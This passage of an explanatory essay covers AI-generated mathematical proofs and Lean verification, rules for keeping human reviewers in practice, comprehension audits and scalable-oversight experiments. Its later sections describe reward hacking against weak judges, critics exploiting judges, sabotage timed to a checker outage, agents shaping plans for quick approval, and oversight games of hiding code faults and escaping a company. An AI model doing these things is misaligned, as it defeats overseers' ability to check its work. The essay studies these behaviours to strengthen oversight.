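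The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean can't check this either, because a proof is valid whether or not it cites the source of its key idea. Only someone who knows the literature will notice the omission.

Credit is even harder to trace when a model may have seen unpublished work. Smithsonian Magazine reports on a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague had put all their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model did not look up users' data, but he says he got no answer when he asked about training. He does not know whether the company used the drafts, and has not accused it of doing so. OpenAI says its researchers and AI agents had no early access to the pair's work. Outside experts can compare published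 arguments, but they would need the company's records to settle whether the drafts were used.

### VP ≠ VNP

The second case needed far less specialised knowledge to check. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. In larger tables, both add up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. A 30-by-30 table has about 2.7 × 10³² such products. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant in about 18,000 arithmetic operations, but nobody has found a comparable one for the permanent.

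In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the formulas that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, which had just proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, published a proof of Valiant's conjecture. The proof shows that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). Any polynomial *nᵏ* equals 2 to the power of *k* log *n*, so for large enough tables the permanent takes more operations than any polynomial allows.

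Anthropic's 70-page paper named Claude as its only author and came with about 73,000 lines of Lean. The company said no human mathematician had checked it, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's bound, with 5/4 in place of Anthropic's 4/3, is slightly weaker but still enough.

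Within a day, specialists could outline how the proofs worked. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explained that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and uses a different known technique for each. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the two companies' methods looked similar "from what little I understand so far". He also considered the Lean certificates stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally require.

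That confidence is easier to justify here than for Yang–Mills, because the statement is short. Fortnow and Gasarch define all the terms it uses in a few paragraphs. Any complexity theorist (someone who studies how many steps a computation needs) could say whether those definitions are right, so thousands of people could probably check the statement with some help from someone who reads Lean. Two companies also reached the same conclusion with separate code, which makes a mistake in the statement less likely.

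Even if both Lean certificates are perfect, people still have to work out what the result means, and experts disagree. VP ≠ VNP is a simpler relative of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow and Gasarch argue that the new methods do not apply to ordinary computers and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson, who was already 95% confident that P and NP differ, is now 96% confident, and he thinks a proof could come within days or take more than a year.

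### Understanding the proofs

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that, the day after OpenAI's October release, hardly anyone appeared to have understood any of the proofs. One of them was for the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how closely a fast computer program can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, read the paper on the night of the release, and Aaronson published her first reactions. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how its proof got around known impossibility results, and she found it unreadable without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for two of the central claims, which it assembled from passages throughout the text.

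In a field without Lean, an unexplained conflict with known results would be a good reason to reject a paper. Moshkovitz's suspicion did no harm here because Lean had checked the proof. But she was then using a model to understand a model's work, so her understanding depended partly on Astra's summary. An expert can check such a summary against the Lean code, whereas a doctor has no equivalent way to check a chatbot's explanation of a diagnosis.

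In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading OpenAI's solution to a problem he had worked on. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. That kind of understanding helps researchers decide what to do next, and nobody has a test for it.

Researchers sometimes check and simplify AI-generated proofs themselves. In November Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast method for a classic problem about connecting points in a network at the lowest total cost. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and that they had carefully verified the argument and then simplified it. This work is useful and requires expertise, but a model can do some of it too. Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

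### New rules for conferences and hiring

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has introduced experimental rules for 2027 in response to rapid advances in generative AI. According to the call for papers, the rules are meant to encourage good papers and clear explanations. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, suspect that they are meant more to limit a flood of AI-generated papers. Each person may be an author on at most five submissions. Authors must be human, give their names and disclose any substantial use of AI. For every paper, at least one author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work and what is new in it.

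Fortnow and Gasarch think the videos will show whether at least one author understands the paper and will discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. They also worry that reviewers may mark down authors whose first language isn't English. A recorded talk is a fairly weak test, since an author can rehearse it and nobody can interrupt with a question.

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a stricter proposal for hiring from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before. One way is a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard and answers questions. Fortnow sees few good alternatives, because candidates can word their AI disclosures misleadingly and many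 recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. Many European institutions already set a similar limit by asking applicants for their three best papers, according to Huiberts in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*.

These proposals would reward the knowledge supervisors need, which counting publications no longer does. But a candidate who can explain a correct proof may still not notice when a theorem is slightly too weak, as OpenAI's first Yang–Mills test was. A committee could check for this by giving candidates a formal statement with a condition missing and asking whether it matches the result named in its title.

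### What doctoral students work on now

A doctoral student in mathematics usually starts with a small open problem that an adviser thinks is within reach. The student learns the literature, tries approaches that fail, and eventually publishes something. Lemire (2026) argues in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good thesis in a few weeks. This is one computer scientist's opinion, but it is plausible given what models have done on much harder problems. If it is right, a thesis is poor evidence that its author can do research.

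Practice is easier to preserve in mathematics than in the other professions. A hospital that sends its normal scans to an AI system takes them away from its trainees, but a student can still try to prove a theorem after a model has proved it, without looking at the model's proof. Lean also gives students immediate and reliable feedback on every step, which beginners in translation rarely get, although it can't show whether an approach is promising.

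The student mainly loses the reward. Few journals will publish a second proof of a small result, and while one student spends three months on a proof, another with an AI subscription may prove the result first. Huiberts describes junior researchers who worry about this and don't know how a committee would value proofs they did not come up with. Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, asks employers in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) to say in this year's job adverts which activities they expect to remain valuable. Otherwise, students have to choose between learning slowly and producing papers quickly without knowing which will lead to a job.

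Enrolment figures can't yet show whether fewer people will train as mathematicians, because students who began doctorates in autumn 2026 had accepted their places before OpenAI's October release. The academic job market was already difficult for other reasons. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Fall Jobs Post 2026*, expect the strongest theory students to find good positions and the next tier to struggle, partly because many universities are short of money. Several departments are nevertheless advertising more than one post, perhaps because they are setting up AI degrees. If the number of young mathematicians falls over the next few years, researchers will have trouble separating the effect of AI proofs from that of university budgets.

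### Work that has no formal proof

Outside mathematics, machine checking works best for software. An engineer can specify exactly what a program should do, and a proof checker can confirm that it does so for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only some. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of names, and the engineer specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets that specification, so the engineer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Omitting that requirement is the mistake in OpenAI's first Yang–Mills test on a tiny scale, and it resembles the missing criterion about dose in the warfarin rubric.

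Nobody can write a complete specification for most software. A company can define what it means for a payment system never to charge a customer twice, and it would have to prove that the system meets that definition. It can't define what it means for the system to be easy to use, so it would have to ask people about that.

Much less can be proved in medicine and law. A diagnosis does not follow by fixed rules from a list of symptoms, and whether a contract term is enforceable may depend on what a judge considers reasonable. Software can check that a quotation appears in the cited case or that a dose is below the legal limit, which saves an expert some tedious work. Experts often disagree on the judgements that remain. Even in physics, the Yang–Mills proof shows only that the theory is mathematically sound, and physicists still need experiments to learn whether it describes real particles.

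How much expert time this saves also depends on how much shorter the claim is than the argument for it. Someone who wants to rely on Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP can read a few paragraphs of definitions and let Lean check most of the 73,000 lines. But a lawyer who receives a ten-page memo from a model has to read all ten pages and probably some of the cases.

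## Pilots, reactor operators and rules that keep skill in practice

Where no proof checker exists, people have to stay good at finding errors themselves, even if a machine now does most of the work that used to keep them in practice. Airlines and nuclear power plants have had this problem for decades. American regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice and bar anyone who falls below it from the controls.

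### What the American rules require

US federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*) require an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short can return only after 40 hours on shift under a qualified colleague's direction, including a full tour of the plant.

The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. Quiet shifts would not prepare operators for an emergency, so operators also sit written examinations, take an operating test every year and practise responding to a set list of events. They practise for a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and for the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They can use a simulator for this practice if it closely resembles the plant.

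These requirements were in force in August 2026 but may change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it was revising its rules on operators' licences. It planned to issue a proposal in June, according to the schedule in its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the previous 90 days. Those who miss the deadline must make three more while observed by a check pilot (a pilot who certifies others), and at least one takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls simulator landings a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

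The 90-day airline rule sets no minimum for flying by hand, so an airline pilot could meet it with very little manual flying. A separate rule for smaller commercial operators, eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, counts only takeoffs and landings that a pilot made as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls".

### Evidence from pilots

Pilots' manual skills seem to depend on recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do more of it, so the study can't prove that recent practice improved their performance.

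Mental skills also appear to fade faster than physical ones. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues in 2014, pilots who relied on automation had kept their ability to control the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. An older review of research on unused skills found the same pattern. Reviewing an AI model's work is almost entirely mental, so reviewers may need more practice than pilots need to maintain their physical control of an aircraft.

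In January 2013, after noticing an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual flying. The agency also had little ability to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't tell whether airlines had followed its advice. The rules for reactor operators avoid much of this problem because shifts are easy to count and every operator takes a test each year.

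### Measuring a reviewer's skill

Gan and Gan ask how much human skill an organisation would choose to keep if it had a good automated checker. Their example is a company whose staff use an automated analysis tool to review software changes. They need a measure of skill that reviewers can't game by rejecting every change, since doing so would catch every error.

The standard measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines the hit rate, the share of faulty items a reviewer flags, with the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items they flag by mistake:

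d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a reviewer flags 50% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. The z of 50% is 0 and the z of 5% is −1.645, so d′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With the checker's help, the same reviewer flags 91.1% of faulty changes and still flags 5% of sound ones, so d′ rises to 2.99. A reviewer who could not tell faulty changes from sound ones would flag both equally often and have a d′ of 0.

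If the reviewer and the checker draw on independent evidence, their combined squared score is the sum of their individual squared scores. The reviewer's squared score is 2.71 alone and 8.96 with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. In the illustration, an untrained person's squared score would be 0.25, so the reviewer's expertise accounts for 2.46 of the 2.71.

The next table uses these formulas to show what that amount of expertise is worth with different checkers, always with 5% false alarms.

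| | Errors detected without expertise | Errors detected with expertise |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 13% | 50% |
| Least informative checker | 47% | 72% |
| Most informative checker | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The same expertise adds 37 percentage points when there is no checker, but only half a point when the best checker is working. A company that pays for training therefore gains almost nothing from it until the checker fails.

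### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan then simulate an organisation that decides how much practice and training to pay for. Its expertise shrinks by 15% each period unless replenished. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time in the long run, usually for several periods in a row. The organisation knows all this and bears all the damage from every error it misses.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
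|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results all come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. They show how a sensible decision can produce a weak fallback. With the best checker, the modelled organisation stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails after working for a long time, the staff detect hardly more than untrained people would. The organisation starts rebuilding skill at once and largely catches up within ten periods.

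The better checker is still worth having on average. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest. The average is the right figure to use if each error does about the same harm whenever it happens, but not if one bad week could be catastrophic.

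A minimum skill standard would change the organisation's choice at modest cost. Suppose the organisation must always keep enough skill to detect half of all errors without its checker. With the best checker, this requirement raises the combined cost of errors, practice and training from 0.70 to 0.81 per period. That is still far below the total of 1.84 with the weakest checker, so the organisation can benefit from the best checker even while maintaining the required skill.

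An organisation has less incentive to keep expertise when others suffer from its errors. One that has the intermediate checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much expertise. When the checker fails, the organisation detects 23% of errors instead of 50%.

### How large a reserve has to be

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff after the checker fails. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its standard, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps.

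| Periods since the checker failed | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Training takes effect in period 4, and skill falls by 10% three times before then. The organisation must therefore start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times the skill its standard requires. If training took effect in period 8, the organisation would need to start with 2.09 times the required skill.

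People already in training reduce the starting level of skill required. If earlier training adds 0.1 each period, it exactly replaces the loss, and a starting level of 1 is enough. A company that stops training juniors because its checker works well therefore needs a bigger reserve of existing skill, but it has also cut off its source of new skill.

### Testing the assumptions

The central result depends on expertise and the checker being substitutes. In some work they may be complements. If a tool flags odd patterns that only a specialist can interpret, a better tool makes the specialist more valuable. In Gan and Gan's equations, the two are always substitutes when reviewers accept a false-alarm rate above about 2.3%. With a stricter limit, they are still substitutes if the checker and an untrained person together catch at least half of the errors, which they probably would with a good AI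 checker.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth after AI was introduced, and later studies make a large, lasting loss less likely. In the model, by contrast, detection at the moment of failure is more than two thirds lower with the best checker than with the weakest. The model's 21.5% figure is its worst case, after a long period without interruptions, and staff initially detect about 28% on average across all the simulated failures.

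In the model, everyone also knows when the checker has failed. A real checker may fail without anyone noticing, for example when programmers start using a language it covers poorly, and a reviewer with automation bias will keep accepting its verdicts. Keeping more skill in reserve does not help if nobody realises they need it. An organisation can look for such failures by regularly testing the checker alone on new cases with known answers.

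A single test of the staff done the same way could easily miss a loss of skill. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures squared d′ with a standard error of about 0.8. If an organisation with the intermediate checker stopped all practice and training, it would lose only 0.37 of squared d′ in one period. To detect that loss, it would need larger tests, repeated tests or results pooled across many reviewers.

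Accepting more false alarms is also a quick remedy that requires no extra skill. If reviewers wrongly hold up 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption rather than 21.5%.

### What the EU AI Act leaves open

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the appointment of competent overseers with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias.

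The nuclear rules are far more specific than the Act, which leaves open how overseers should stay in practice and, as Gan and Gan add, how anyone would verify that they are still competent when the AI is unavailable. A hospital might satisfy Article 26 on paper by appointing a radiologist who was excellent five years ago but has read every scan with AI since.

A single required amount of practice would not suit every use the Act covers, because overseeing a recruitment tool and reading head scans require different amounts. Professional bodies could set the amount for each use. Gan and Gan suggest rules structured like those for reactor operators, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the AI, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The error rate the organisation is willing to accept would determine the minimum.

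Overseers also need more than competence. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible but lack the power to prevent harm. A well-practised reviewer with two minutes per case and no authority to stop a release is in that position.

### How careless approval could affect training

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which poor oversight also makes the next AI system harder to oversee. Suppose a coding agent asks its user to approve forty steps in an afternoon, and by the thirtieth the user has stopped reading. If the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to write plans that people approve quickly. Such plans tend to be confident, short on detail and easy to skim, so the next user finds even less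 to question.

There is evidence for parts of this loop. Users report approval fatigue, and people trust and prefer models that flatter them, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak AI grader in their rubric experiments, a growing share of the model's new credit was undeserved, and a tired human might have a similar effect. But nobody has shown the whole loop in a deployed product, and it should be weaker where developers train on automatic tests instead of approvals.

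Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of safeguards, several of which resemble the practice rules in aviation and nuclear power:

- Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's.
- Managers plant known errors in the AI's output. Reviewers who miss them take a break, move to other work or retrain.
- Reviewers rotate between tasks and have limits on how long they work without a break.
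- The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval.

Planted errors are probably the most useful of these, because they test reviewers during ordinary work and directly measure what they miss. Reactor operators' simulated emergencies serve the same purpose. Someone has to track the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss, and the method doesn't test whether reviewers would catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

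Some other safeguards involve monitoring the reviewers. A company could track whether they spend less time on each case while approving just as many, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data in performance reviews. Reviewers who know the company times them may also leave a case open while they do something else. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave the safeguards out.

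Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" goes further than the evidence. The claim relies partly on self-reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, and the experienced Norwegian endoscopists did about as well after their software was removed as before. Better-aligned models may eventually make human oversight unnecessary, but someone would first have to establish that a model is aligned well enough, and human judgement is one of the ways to do that.

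### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want to find out whether researchers at AI companies still understand their own work. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves the results. That person doesn't have to understand how the result works. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

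In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, study it, and then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of about ninety minutes, those people explain what the change does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. Each important part has to be understood by at least one of them. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the field can't yet do that.

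If the team fails, the company must pause releasing anything that depends on the work until the team has corrected the weakness. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authorisation to release anything. The organisation bears the consequences, and individuals should not face discipline, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

Random audits would detect a widespread loss of understanding much sooner than a rare one. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5% of it, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

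Nobody has run a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, excluding training the auditors and giving them access. Each audit would therefore take auditors about 45 hours and company staff about seven. A large AI company could easily pay for this work, but suitable auditors may be harder to find because they need expertise comparable to the researchers' and independence from the companies that employ most people with that expertise.

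Staff could also cram for the meeting, although short notice and follow-up questions make that harder. A bigger problem is that people who can explain their work may still overlook a mistake in it, which is also true of the proposed chalk talks for mathematicians. Reactor operators take both a written examination and a practical test, and an AI company could similarly combine audits with tests of whether staff catch planted errors.

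The table compares the existing rules with these proposals.

| | Required practice | How it tests people | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | 56 to 60 hours a quarter | Written examination and annual operating test | Supervised shifts or more training |
| Airline pilots (90-day rule) | Three takeoffs and landings | A check pilot observes those who have lapsed | Three supervised takeoffs and landings |
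| EU AI Act | No amount specified | No test specified | No procedure specified |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Regular work without AI | Planted errors | Break, rotation or retraining |
| Bodkin and colleagues | None | Oral examination on their own work | Release paused |

Competition may be the main obstacle to the audits. A company that pauses a release while its rivals carry on could lose customers, so it has a reason to set an easy standard. Bodkin and colleagues recommend starting with a voluntary trial in which failures have no binding consequences, and making audits mandatory once auditors have more experience. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has committed to letting them test what its staff understand.

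### When a second checker or a pause is better

Practice matters most where people have to act at once. A pilot has to take over immediately when the autopilot disconnects, but a company can usually wait if its code checker goes down for an afternoon. Gan and Gan accept that the necessary human reserve may be small, or even zero, if an organisation can safely delay its decisions.

A second checker can also replace a lot of skill. Suppose the organisation with the intermediate checker wants to detect 90% of errors during an interruption, with 5% false alarms. It would need expertise of 8.31, more than three times the 2.46 it has. With a second, independent checker as good as the one that failed, it would need only 2.06, less than it already has. But two AI models trained on similar data, or relying on the same faulty reference material, may miss the same errors, and the second would then add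 much less.

The case for these alternatives is strongest against deliberate sabotage by an AI model. A model attempting sabotage would wait until the checker had just failed, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors. To detect 99% of attempts during an interruption, with 5% false alarms, people would need expertise of 15.5, over six times the level at the organisation with the intermediate checker. No plausible amount of practice would achieve that. The company would do better to suspend the work until its monitoring is running again, or to use the output of a weaker model it trusts.

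## Experiments in which people supervise work beyond their own expertise

A company short of skilled reviewers might manage with less skilled ones if AI gives them enough help. The better that help works, the fewer experts the company needs. For example, a junior doctor with an AI critic might catch mistakes in a model's diagnosis that only a specialist would catch today.

### Sandwiching

Researchers call the usual test of this idea sandwiching because the model's ability at the task lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written. Once they think they have succeeded, experts grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model that knew more than any person, except that experts can still tell them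 whether their method worked.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified experiment of this kind in 2022. Ten people worked with a chatbot that often made mistakes. Five of them answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other five answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. The researchers used existing answer keys, so no experts helped grade the answers.

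| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers, earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They learned to trust it on single facts but to distrust its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

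But their confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. Even when the group's vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was wrong 19% of the time. The experiment was also easier than real supervision, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. From each group of five, the researchers also left out one person who had done very well without the model.

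The gap that AI help could close was wider on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Specialists scored about 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored about 34% even with full access to the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

But models soon scored higher than the specialists, so they no longer fell between non-experts and specialists, as sandwiching requires. A specialist's own answer is then a poor guide to whether the non-experts supervised the model well. Researchers can still use the answer key, which is more reliable than a typical specialist because the people who wrote the questions knew them best.

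### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Bowman and colleagues gave people an ordinary chatbot. In a debate, the judge also hears from a second model, which argues against the first. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

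The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. They had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Reading the story | about 89% or more | 93% |

People who saw only a debate did nearly as well as people who had read the story. The researchers also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The consultancy result is a worry for everyday supervision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

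The judges in this experiment, though, lacked information rather than ability. Anyone can understand a verified quotation from a story, but a non-expert who reads one from a paper on kidney disease may not know whether it settles the question.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and GPQA, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, judges did better with debate than when answering alone, but not as well as when they were shown the text. When the judges lacked knowledge or skill instead, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone.

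In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and judges found it just as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. They rejected wrong choices much more often in debate. So a company that trained a model with a single consultant and a weak judge could reinforce the model's mistakes.

### What newer experiments have added

The most relevant new experiment with people is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts judged debates on scientific topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief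 about the topic.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy was 51.3% before it and 48.8% after. The best method for groups was a weighted vote, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The gain from debate is probably real (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Judges in Khan and colleagues' earlier study reached 88%. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but verified quotations from the hidden story may well explain much of that earlier success.

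Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. A company that replaces its human judges with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a second copy acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged the solution. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, which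 for a program could mean working through an input that would break it, according to the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were all models. But people who lack expertise seem to have a similar weakness. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the AI's output critically, while novices more often copied the output or checked it only superficially. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to get less of the task done.

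AI help can also stop people from admitting that they need an expert. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 people, using questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time when advice appeared automatically. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to say "I don't know", but they still said it far less than people without AI. An organisation that expects non-experts to refer hard cases to experts would have to counter this effect, perhaps by having them record their own answer before seeing the AI's advice.

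### Training a model with a critic

Results from training are more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker Gemini model to judge a stronger one's solutions to mathematics problems, and trained the stronger model on those verdicts. Without a critic, the stronger model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model as both solver and critic, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution.

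| What decided the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using an answer key. The judge could solve only 67% of the problems itself, so a weaker supervisor improved a stronger model. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. A company with no answer key can't tell when its model's accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

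In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

### How success depends on the gap

A weaker supervisor can apparently manage a somewhat stronger model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly this breaks down as the gap grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

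chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A player 100 points behind wins 36% of games, one 200 points behind wins 24%, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model a general rating, based on which of two chatbots' answers people prefer, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of four oversight games. In Mafia, five villagers talk to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In debate, a judge has to pick the correct side. In the third game, a model hides a fault in a program and an inspector looks for it. In the fourth, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company.

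General ability helped more in some roles than in others. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not fool judges more often. In the game with hidden faults, greater ability helped the model hiding the fault more than it helped the inspector, mostly because stronger models were better at producing a fault that worked. A model 400 points ahead in general ability may therefore have a much larger or smaller lead over its supervisor in an oversight task.

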